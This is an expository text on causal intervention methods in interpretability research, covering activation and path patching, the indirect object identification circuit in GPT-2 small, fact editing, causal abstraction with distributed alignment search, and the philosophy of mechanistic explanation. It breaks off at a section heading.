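Causal mediation analysis divides a total effect into the part that passes through a chosen component, the mediator, and the part that does not. Vig and colleagues used it to study gender bias in GPT-2. Given "The nurse said that", one version of the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect of the replacement was therefore to multiply the ratio by more than 90.

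They then measured two further effects for each mediator, such as a neuron:

- For the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse". Any change in the ratio must have bypassed the neuron.
- For the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the text but set the neuron to its value for "man". This is activation patching, and any change in the ratio must have passed through the neuron.

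One study of attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. It changed "she" to "he" and measured how much of the effect on the model's preference between the continuations passed through each head. In the small GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as changing all of them.

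Vig and colleagues also compared the effect of changing all the heads at once with the sum of the effects of changing each one separately. The two differed by 0.7 to 11.3 per cent, so the heads contributed mostly independently to this behaviour. This is evidence that at least some of a deep network can be studied in parts, but it covers only one kind of component and one kind of bias. Groups of components could interact much more strongly in other tasks.

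### Patching one connection

Activation patching changes a component's output for every later component that reads it, while path patching changes it for only one of them and can therefore measure each route separately. In the earlier example, where B = 3A and C = 2A + B, sending the new value of A only to C would raise C by 2, the direct effect, and sending it only to B would raise C by the other 3.

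In a transformer, a researcher can do this in four runs. The first two record the activations for an original prompt and an altered one. The third uses the original prompt, gives the sending head its value from the altered prompt, and freezes all the other heads at their original values. The researcher records the resulting input to the receiving component. The fourth run uses the original prompt again, replaces only that component's input with the recorded one, and computes everything after it normally.

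In the third run, one receiver gets the sending head's altered value, while in the fourth run every other component receives the head's original value. No single setting of the head's output could produce this combination. Woodward's conditions still apply if the variable is the input to the receiving component instead of the output of the sending one. These variables are finer-grained, and the program can set them just as exactly.

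### A causal chain in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used path patching to trace one behaviour of GPT-2 small almost end to end. The model tends to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, so the task is called indirect object identification.

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 per cent of the time. The average gap was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that does something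 similar.

| Class of heads | Number | Layers (0 to 11) | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | 0, 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Previous token heads | 2 | 2, 4 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word |
| Induction heads | 4 | 5, 6 | At the second "John", use that copy to locate the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | 7, 8 | At the final word, steer later heads away from "John" |
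| Name mover heads | 3 | 9, 10 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | 10, 11 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | 9 to 11 | Supply the name if the name movers are disabled |

The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. For the altered prompts, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so no name appeared twice and there was no longer only one plausible answer.

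Wang and colleagues first patched the connection from each head to the logits. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 stood out because their altered values greatly reduced the gap between the two names. These heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To check that these heads copied whatever name they attended to, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

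Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attended to "Mary" instead of "John". They patched the connections from earlier heads to the name movers' queries, which help determine where a head attends. Four earlier heads, called the S-inhibition heads, affected where the name movers attended. When the researchers gave all four altered values, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

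The S-inhibition heads turned out to convey two things about the repeated name, its position and its identity. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in activations from sentences in which one or both pointed to the wrong name. They found that a simple formula predicted the logit gap fairly well:

gap ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

Each variable is 1 when the information is correct and −1 when it points to the wrong name. Identity is 0 when the information concerns an unrelated name. When both are correct, the formula predicts a gap of 3.30, and the actual gap was 3.55. When both are reversed, it predicts −3.30, and the actual gap was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". This is the kind of answer to a what-if question that Woodward requires.

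Wang and colleagues then looked for the source of the position information. They patched the connections to the S-inhibition heads' values, the vectors that determine what a head passes on, and found two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. Changing the position information in these heads produced at least 88 per cent of the reduction in the gap that came from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not their positions produced less than 8 per cent of that reduction. Finally, they patched the connections to the induction heads' keys and found the two previous token heads.

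For every link, Wang and colleagues changed what one component received from another and measured the effect on the final logits. This produced a causal chain through a transformer with each step supported by interventions, but the chain is incomplete. They did not intervene on individual paths through the feed-forward networks, so a "direct" connection between two heads may pass through these networks. The model still worked when they removed any single feed-forward layer except the first, but it failed when they removed all the feed-forward layers after the first. They also could not explain how the S-inhibition heads find the second "John".

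### How well the circuit accounts for the behaviour

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by applying mean ablation to all the attention heads outside it, a test they called faithfulness. The average gap fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses. If a model has two separate mechanisms that can each do the job, a circuit containing only one of them would pass the test. A smaller circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and some minor ones came within 0.1 of the full model's gap. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only when they disabled all three name movers and the gap fell by just 5 per cent, an example of self-repair.

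Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. The circuit and model did behave alike when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal left the two as much as 3.09 apart. The circuit thus describes the intact model much better than it describes the model with certain sets of heads removed.

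Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict how the model could be made to fail. Because the circuit relies on detecting repeated names, mentioning Mary twice should make the model more likely to favour "John", the wrong answer. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model favoured "John" 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors. They admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit, but the result is evidence that the account applies beyond the sentences used to find it.

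Later researchers have kept the broad outline of the circuit but questioned how to score it. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda argued that negative heads, which hurt performance, make a circuit hard to judge, because a researcher could match the full model's performance by finding only half of the helpful heads and leaving out all the negative ones. They called this an unsolved problem. They also noted that backup heads make the name movers look less important than they are, and do not fit the usual definition of a circuit well.

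The task remains a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study why GPT-2 small sometimes fails, and reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent, well below the 99.3 per cent that Wang and colleagues reported. The gap is probably because ranking the right name above every other token is harder than ranking it above one other name. The circuit is now so well known that AI systems can describe it from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 outlines the main classes of heads, though it wrongly credits Anthropic with the discovery. An AI agent that appears to rediscover the circuit may therefore just be remembering it.

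### Locating facts and editing them

Changing the part of a model that tracing identifies as the cause of a behaviour may not be the best way to change that behaviour. The main evidence for this comes from research on how models recall facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a form of activation patching that they called causal tracing. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually made it give a wrong answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal activation to its original value.

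Across 1,000 facts in a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward networks in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect at that position. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers store facts about the subject. They then built ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such layer to make the model, for example, place the Space Needle in Paris.

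ROME worked well, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that causal tracing did not explain why. For 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well ROME could change the fact by editing that layer. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

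Hase and colleagues then tried to make editing more like tracing by erasing facts, strengthening them, and training the model to give the right answer despite the noise. At best, the tracing results explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation in editing success.

They think causal tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where a change can best override it, so they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Suppose an output is the sum of P and Q, where P is normally 5 and Q is normally 0. Restoring P in a damaged run brings the output back to 5, and restoring Q does nothing. But someone who wants the output to be 2 can lower either P to 2 or Q to −3. Both interventions are surgical, and both variables are causes of the output in Woodward's sense, but only P explains why the output was 5.

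The two methods also differ in that tracing changes activations during one run, while ROME changes weights permanently. The findings of Hase and colleagues are therefore compatible with successful causal tracing, but they undermine the common practice of editing a component and observing the expected change to confirm that the component is responsible for a behaviour.

Wang and Veitch strengthened this objection in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025). They studied a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,024 attention heads. A published method had used probes to select 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness. Editing these heads with the original technique made the model's answers more truthful, while editing 16 random heads had much less effect. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set. Editing the selected heads now worked about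 as well as retraining the heads throughout the model, but so did editing the random ones. Editing just one head also matched that performance for 5 of 24 heads chosen at random. Edits in many places can evidently produce the same behaviour, so an edit's success is weak evidence of where the behaviour normally comes from.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, partly defend tracing. They agree that methods which measure only a component's effect on the output are poor guides to editing, and suggest that such methods favour the components that turn a fact into an answer over those that look it up. If an edit affects only the components that produce the answer, the model still has the old fact and may reveal it when asked in a different way.

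In a study of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, researchers identified the layers where information about an athlete's sport first appeared, and edited only those. When they changed the sports of selected athletes, these edits carried over to multiple-choice questions far better than edits guided by output alone. They then retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. Up to 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten facts came back after edits guided by output, but only about 20 per cent after edits to the identified layers. The advantage was much smaller when they edited the facts about every athlete in a sport at once.

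Guo and colleagues used probes to find the lookup layers for the sports facts, so their choice of layers rested partly on correlation. For a second, more varied set of facts, they used path patching. They first found the components that affected the logits directly, then the feed-forward layers that acted through those components. Edits to these earlier layers again held up best when the researchers rephrased the questions. Tracing helped with editing in this case, once it covered the intermediate steps as well as the final output.

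## The view that causes should be sought in higher-level variables

GPT-2 small is a small model, yet the circuit that explains its behaviour on one kind of sentence contains 26 attention heads. A complete record of every neuron would be far longer and would explain less about why the model predicted "Mary". Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and others at Stanford University therefore look for explanations with far fewer variables than the network has. On their view, a short algorithm explains a network if changing a step of the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

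Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, start from Woodward's idea of causal explanation. They write that in an obvious sense "we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model", because its weights and arithmetic determine everything it does. But people cannot understand the model's behaviour from those facts. They compare networks to the weather and the economy, which scientists also study by grouping many small variables into a few large ones. Researchers cannot set every air molecule, but they can measure and change the small variables of a network "with perfect precision and accuracy", so they can test a high-level explanation by experiment and reject it if it fails.

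If this works, it also answers Grimsley and colleagues' second argument, about human comprehension, because a network with billions of weights might still implement a three-step algorithm.

### When an algorithm describes a network

Stanford AI Lab illustrates the idea with a small network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separately, and then combines the partial sum with the third. Checking the network's answers cannot confirm this, because a network that began by adding the last two numbers would give the same answers. The test is to change the partial sum:

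1. Run the algorithm on 1, 3 and 5, the base input. The partial sum is 4 and the answer is 9.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6, the source input. The partial sum is 9 and the answer is 15.
3. Run the base input again, but replace its partial sum with the one from the source. The answer is now 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Do the same in the network, copying the activation that is supposed to hold the partial sum. If the network also outputs 14, this is a piece of evidence for the hypothesis.

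If the network instead added the last two numbers first, and the researcher copied that partial sum, the output would be 1 + 11 = 12.

This operation is called an interchange intervention. It changes the network in the same way as activation patching, but the researcher uses the algorithm to predict what each patch should do. Because the values come from real runs, the researcher does not have to guess what number the network would use for a partial sum of 9.

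The general definition needs a low-level model L (the network), a high-level model H (the algorithm) and an alignment between them. The alignment pairs each variable of H with some of the variables of L, and supplies a function, τ, that translates their values. For example, τ might turn an activation of 0.7 into "true". H is a causal abstraction of L under this alignment if the following holds for every input x and every intervention i that the alignment can translate:

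τ(L with intervention i, run on x) = H with intervention τ(i), run on τ(x)

The researcher gets the same result either by intervening on the network and translating the outcome, or by translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm.

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers use a graded measure called interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps on which network and algorithm give the same output ÷ all swaps tested

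*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) says that a score of 1 for every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. Even then, other algorithms might also score 1. With numbers from 0 to 9, the addition network has 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source, so researchers could test every pair. For a language model, they can test only a sample.

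Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use another adding network to show what this test can reveal that probing can't. For the input 1, 3 and 5, the network's three neurons hold 4, 9 and 5, but the output depends only on the second. A probe would recover the partial sum, 1 + 3, from the first neuron without error. An interchange intervention that set this neuron to 9 would show that it has no effect, because the output would stay at 9 when the algorithm predicts 14.

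The same study applied the method to networks that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The sentences combined several quantifiers, such as "every" and "some", with negation. A model based on BERT, an early transformer, answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly and matched parts of a logical algorithm for the task. A recurrent network answered 46 per cent correctly and showed no such match.

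### Learning where a variable is stored

Early versions of the method assumed that each high-level variable had its own group of neurons. Superposition makes this unlikely. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem using a two-neuron network that outputs "true" only if both its inputs are true. The network outputs "true" when the neurons' values sum to more than 1.8.

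| First input | Second input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| False | True | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| True | False | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | False |
| True | True | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

Suppose neuron 1 is taken to stand for the first input, with "false, true" as the base and "true, true" as the source. Under the algorithm, replacing the first input should turn the output to "true". But copying neuron 1 gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays "false". The alignment fails because neuron 1's value also depends on the second input. It would still be right for 15 of the 16 possible swaps, so a mistaken alignment can get a high score.

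The fault lies in the choice of variables. The pair of neurons is a point on a plane, and turning the axes of the plane by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates:

first coordinate = 0.94 × neuron 1 + 0.34 × neuron 2

second coordinate = −0.34 × neuron 1 + 0.94 × neuron 2

The first coordinate now equals the first input (0 for false, 1 for true), and the second coordinate equals the second input. Changing the first coordinate from 0 to 1 in the base run changes the neurons' values to 0.60 and 1.28, and the output becomes "true". All 16 swaps now agree with the algorithm.

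Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. The researcher picks a place in the network and an algorithm to test, and generates many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, the program rotates both activations, copies some of the source's coordinates into the base, rotates the result back and lets the network finish:

new activation = R⁻¹[(1 − m) × R(base) + m × R(source)]

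Here R is the rotation, R⁻¹ undoes it, and m is 1 for the copied coordinates and 0 for the rest. Training adjusts R to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible, and leaves the network's weights unchanged. The copied coordinates span a subspace, which is a set of directions in the space of activations.

A rotation is a fairly restrictive alignment because it preserves all lengths and angles. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method more generally, allowing any learnable invertible function. But if this function is unrestricted, researchers can fit almost any algorithm to a network.

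Geiger and colleagues reached a perfect score on two tasks. In one, a small network received two pairs of items and determined whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither. In the other, a language model determined whether one sentence followed from another when they differed by a single word, as with "dog" and "mammal". The algorithm for the second task had a variable for whether the first word implied the second.

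Further analysis showed that, in the language model, the subspace for "the first word implies the second" held the two words separately. Copying both words also copies whatever relation they have, so the swap gave the right result even though the network had not yet worked out the relation. In the matching task, by contrast, Geiger and colleagues could not split the subspace in this way, and they concluded that the network had computed whether the items were equal. A perfect score therefore establishes what happens when a subspace is swapped, but learning what the subspace contains requires further tests.

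### The price-tagging experiment

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, took the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that others had already trained to follow instructions. They gave it prompts such as "Please say yes only if it costs between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars", followed by "otherwise no" and a price. Alpaca gave the right answer 85 per cent of the time. They tested four algorithms that would solve the task perfectly:

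- *Left boundary* first works out whether the price is above the lower limit. The last step combines this with a check of the upper limit.
- *Left and right boundary* works out both comparisons separately and says yes if both are true.
- *Mid-point distance* finds the middle of the range and says yes if the price is within half the range's width of it. For a range of 3.50 to 8.50, the price must be within 2.50 of 6.00.
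- *Bracket identity* stores the two limits together as one variable and compares the price with them at the end.

One of their examples tests the left boundary algorithm. The base prompt has a range of 2.50 to 7.50 and a price of 1.50, which is too low, so the answer is no. The source prompt has a range of 3.50 to 8.50 and a price of 9.50, which is too high, so the answer is also no. The variable "above the lower limit" is false in the base and true in the source. Copying it into the base changes the algorithm's output to yes, because 1.50 is below the upper limit of 7.50.

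This test is demanding because only copying the result of the comparison should change the answer to yes. Both original answers were no, so copying an answer from one run to the other could not change it. Copying the price would not change it either, because 9.50 is above the base prompt's upper limit.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate alignment at each of several token positions in seven of Alpaca's 32 layers. They used an extended version of the method that also learns how many coordinates a variable needs. The table gives the best score for each algorithm, with the approximate score for a random rotation as a baseline.

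| Algorithm | Best interchange intervention accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two boundary algorithms did much better than the other two. They are compatible with each other, since the first is a less detailed version of the second. The boundary variables were clearest around layer 10, at tokens shortly after the price. Wu and colleagues think the model later copies them to the final token, where it produces the answer. Each variable needed only roughly 200 to 400 of the 4,096 available dimensions, or 5 to 10 per cent.

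Because training searches for a rotation that gives the predicted outputs, it might create an effect that has little to do with how the model normally works. This is a serious concern because Wang and Veitch found that training can produce effective edits at randomly chosen heads. To check for this, Wu and colleagues ran the same search on a network of the same design with random weights, which could not do the task. The best score was 0.69, close to the 0.66 that always giving the most common answer would achieve, and it fell to zero when they changed the prompts.

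Alpaca's alignments still worked after such changes. Wu and colleagues trained an alignment on the range 5.49 to 8.49 and tested it on 2.51 to 5.51, where it scored 0.95, slightly higher than on the original range. The best score was 0.83 when they added irrelevant sentences such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights", and also when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". The subspace therefore probably holds a comparison that Alpaca uses on many versions of the task.

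The explanation is still approximate, since about one swap in seven disagreed with the two-boundary algorithm even at the best location. Some disagreement was expected, because Alpaca makes mistakes and the algorithm does not. But when Wu and colleagues used only prompts that Alpaca answered correctly, the score rose only from 0.86 to 0.88, so Alpaca's mistakes explain only a small part of the disagreement. The low scores for the other two algorithms do not rule them out, because a rotation could miss a variable that the network stores in a more complicated way.

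The explanation also leaves out a large part of the chain. It accounts well for what Alpaca would have said if the price had counted as above the lower limit, but not for how the model compares 1.50 with 2.50. Explaining that comparison would require another algorithm with more variables, and another round of tests.

Wu and colleagues calculated that the method was feasible on a larger model, though they did not try it. The rotation for Alpaca is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 17 million. For BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, the rotation would have about 205 million numbers, which they thought one processor could train. This works only for one token position at a time. Treating ten positions in Alpaca as a single space would take nearly 1.7 billion numbers, too many for the hardware they had.

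They also struggled to find problems with intermediate steps that the models could solve, though they tried several models with up to 30 billion parameters. Current models can solve much harder problems, which removes this obstacle but makes another limitation more important. Stanford's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), the project's web page, acknowledges that the researcher must supply the algorithm in advance, which is unrealistic for many real applications. Listing the ways a model might write a legal argument is much harder than listing the ways it might check a price against two limits.

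### Whether a higher-level variable can be a cause

In Alpaca, the variable "the price is above the lower limit" is a summary of some of the activations rather than something separate from them, so nobody can change it without changing the activations. But the activations can change while the variable stays the same, because many slightly different activations would all count as "above the lower limit". Philosophers call this one-way dependence supervenience.

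Woodward's second condition forbids an intervention from affecting the outcome by a route that bypasses its target. This condition is hard to apply to the boundary variable, because anything that sets the variable also sets the activations that make it up, and these affect the answer. If the activations count as a separate route, every intervention on the variable is fat-handed, meaning that it violates the condition. By the same reasoning, air pressure could never cause a storm, because nobody can change the pressure without changing the motion of the molecules.

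Woodward later amended his conditions to avoid this result. As Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel explain in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, an intervention may now change both a variable and the lower-level variables on which it supervenes. They call such interventions "permissibly fat-handed". Under the amended conditions, swapping the subspace in Alpaca can be a legitimate intervention on the boundary variable, and the variable can be a cause of the answer.

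Baumgartner and colleagues object that the amendment is circular if someone uses it to find out what a whole is made of, because doing so requires already knowing which lower-level variables are exempt. They also note that Woodward meant the amendment for testing causes, not for discovering parts. The circularity is a real problem in biology but less of one in a network, where the researcher defines the high-level variable by a formula that names the activations it depends on.

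In a network, the word "higher-level" can refer to two separate steps. The first is the rotation. Geiger and colleagues call this kind of change a translation, because it keeps all the detail of the original model. The two rotated coordinates in the earlier example contain the same information as the two neurons, and the network's arithmetic could be rewritten in terms of them. Changing one coordinate while holding the other fixed is then an ordinary surgical intervention. It looks fat-handed only when the network is described by its neurons, because both neurons change.

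The second step loses detail because it treats many different activations as the same value, such as "true". This brings back the problem of total cholesterol, where one total can stand for mixtures with opposite effects. Interchange interventions can check for this problem. Each source prompt supplies its own version of "true", and if the versions had different effects on the answer, many swaps would fail. Alpaca's score of 0.90 suggests that most versions of "above the lower limit" have interchangeable effects on the answer. This conclusion assumes that the swap works through the model's usual route to the answer. In what researchers call the subspace illusion, it works through a different route.

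### Whether the activations are parts of a mechanism

A causal chain from the price through the comparison to the answer stays at one level of description. The further claim that certain activations are parts of the mechanism for judging prices connects two levels. Philosophers call this relation constitutive relevance, and the best-known test for it is Craver's mutual manipulability. On this test, a part's behaviour is relevant to the behaviour of the whole if intervening on the part changes the whole and intervening on the whole changes the part. For example, a chemical that blocks the flow of potassium in a Mimosa affects the folding of its leaves, and touching the plant to make it fold affects the flow of potassium.

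In Alpaca, the whole is the model's sorting of prices and the part is the activity of the subspace. Researchers can change the answer by swapping this activity, and they can change the activity by putting a different price in the prompt, so the subspace passes both tests. In the adding network, the idle neuron that held the partial sum would pass only the second test, so Craver's criterion correctly excludes it.

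The philosopher Felipe Romero argued in 2015 that there is no causation between the levels of a mechanism, and others have since developed the point. In the version that Baumgartner and colleagues give, it applies to the Mimosa as follows:

1. A touch causes the leaves to fold.
2. The leaves cannot fold differently unless at least one part behaves differently, so the touch also makes a difference to a part.
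3. The touch therefore causes both changes. Either it changes the part by way of the folding, or it affects the two by separate routes.
4. The folding and the change in the part happen at the same time, and simultaneous changes cannot cause one another. This rules out the first option.
5. The touch is therefore a common cause of both, and a fat-handed intervention.

Nobody can then carry out the second half of Craver's test with a surgical intervention. Changing Alpaca's prompt changes early activations, and these lead to the activity that makes up the sorting of the price. The change in prompt does not alter the subspace by first altering the sorting. So Alpaca's judgement of the price does not cause the activations that constitute it. Activations in layer 10 can still cause the answer, because the model computes the answer later.

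Baumgartner and Gebharter showed that Craver's account, combined with Woodward's original conditions, implies that nothing is ever part of a mechanism, because the interventions the account requires cannot exist. Bert Leuridan accepts that wholes and parts cause each other, but this creates instantaneous causal loops, and few have followed him. Woodward's amended conditions do not help on their own, because they also make wholes and parts cause each other. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore add the requirement that, for X to cause Y, some intervention must be able to change X strictly before Y changes.

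This removes the contradiction but leaves a problem of evidence. If every intervention on the whole is a common cause of changes in the whole and a part, that alone could explain why they change together, even if the part did not belong to the mechanism. Baumgartner and Gebharter propose to keep looking for an intervention that changes the whole without changing any of the supposed parts. If the whole and the parts were merely separate effects of the same causes, someone should eventually find one. If every attempt fails, so that all known interventions on the whole are fat-handed, the best explanation is that the whole consists of those parts, though a later discovery could always overturn this conclusion.

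No search is necessary for a subspace, because its coordinates are sums of neuron activations and so cannot change unless a neuron changes. But the same is true of a randomly chosen direction that the model never uses. The criterion can therefore show that a coordinate consists of neuron activations, but not that it affects the model's output. Showing that requires swapping the coordinate's value and observing the output.

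### Changing one part at each level

Baumgartner and colleagues later proposed a test that needs only one intervention. They call an intervention on a part horizontally surgical if any changes it makes to the part and the whole happen at the same time, and if it directly changes at most one thing on each level below the whole. If such an intervention changes both the part and the whole, the part belongs to the mechanism.

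They illustrate this with an amplifier that has two transistors, each with a heat sink. The heat sinks are inside the amplifier but do not help to amplify the signal. A change in voltage affects both the amplification and the temperature of a heat sink, but the heat sink changes later, so it fails the timing requirement. Smashing a heat sink and a transistor together with a hammer would change the heat sink and the amplification at once, but the blow would directly change two parts on the same level.

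They prove this by contradiction. Suppose that a horizontally surgical intervention changes a part that does not belong to the mechanism, and that the whole changes at the same time. The whole cannot change unless a part that does belong to the mechanism, on the same level as the first, changes with it. Since the two parts change simultaneously, neither caused the other, so the intervention must have changed both directly, which means it was not horizontally surgical.

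Swapping a subspace can pass this test if the whole subspace counts as one part. If the parts are neurons, the swap fails, because a variable that takes up 200 to 400 rotated coordinates in Alpaca will normally involve many neurons. Baumgartner and colleagues assume that investigators already know what the parts are and where they are, as they do with transistors. A subspace has no location of its own in this sense, since two perpendicular subspaces can be spread across the same neurons. The proof establishes only that passing the test is sufficient for a swap to have changed part of the mechanism, so a swap that fails may still have done so.

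Stanford NLP's *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms*, a tutorial for the software behind the Alpaca experiment, notes that several places in the model aligned well with the same higher-level variable. Some of them may be successive links in a chain, as Wu and colleagues' suggestion about copying implies. If others work side by side, swapping only one would leave the model with two conflicting records of whether the price was above the lower limit. The algorithm has only one such variable, so it cannot be used to predict which record would determine the answer.

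## Whether changing one part disturbs the rest of the model

A program can change one part of a language model and hold the rest fixed, but even a precise edit can give misleading results. It may put the model in a state that no text would produce, and then the result reveals little about how the model normally works. Or later parts of the model may react to the edit and hide what the edited part was doing.

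### States that no text would produce

Patching part of an activation combines numbers from two runs, and the combination may be unnatural even though each set of numbers is natural. Similarly, one person's height and another's weight may describe a body unlike anyone's. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues prove that such combinations are hard to avoid. Suppose the states that a model normally enters fill a disc of radius r, centred at (0, 0). The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre.

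The same can happen with every convex shape (one without dents or holes) except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. In such a box, any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the others, so combining coordinates from different points never gives a point outside the box. Activations in a language model are unlikely to be that independent of one another.

Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods:

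- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input.
- A sparse autoencoder, which is a separately trained network, rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features.
- Distributed alignment search swaps a learned subspace, as in the experiment on Alpaca's price judgements.

They measured how far the altered activations were from natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They did not conclude that the methods are invalid, because an unnatural state may not affect what the model does next.

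Some departures from the activations a model normally produces are harmless. If a layer multiplies an activation h by its weights W, adding a change v for which Wv = 0 has no effect on the result, since W(h + v) = Wh. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a number, replacing 3 with 0.5 makes no difference, even if 0.5 never occurs alongside the rest of that activation. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim being made. Adding v doesn't change the result of the multiplication, but it can still make a claim about how much each weight contributed to that result false.

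A departure from natural activations is pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs do not. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that classifies an input as A when the activations of its three neurons sum to more than zero. There are two natural inputs of each class. Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between the classes to each class B activation, which should change the network's output from B to A.

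| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but the first works through neuron 3, which no natural input activates. Moving that patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states turns off neuron 3, and the network no longer outputs class A. Someone who looked only at the outputs would count the first patch as evidence of how the network recognises class A.

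An unnatural state can also seem harmless until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the same patch gives the expected answer while a separate context signal is below 0.75. Above 0.75, the patched network gives a third answer, C, which it would normally give only when the signal is at least 1. To rule out such effects, researchers would have to test every context, which is impossible in practice.

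Like Jain and Wallace's adversarial attention weights, these patches can mislead even when they change only the intended part of the model. The network would have output A if the activation had taken that value, but it does not follow that the network normally classifies class A inputs in the same way.

Grant and colleagues propose a partial remedy for distributed alignment search. For each swap, they average natural activations in which the variables already have the values the swap should produce. They then penalise the search for every altered activation that is far from this average. On the Alpaca task, a light penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate.

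Grant and colleagues also tried a version of the penalty on an artificial task with ten classes. Searching with the penalty alone, instead of with the network's outputs, reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. Swaps that stayed closer to natural activations also worked better on classes that the search had not used. Across 30 searches, the distance explained 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on those classes. Staying close to natural states makes a hidden pathway less likely but does not rule one out. The method also needs natural examples with the right values, which were so rare in the Alpaca data that the researchers had to generate more.

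### The subspace illusion

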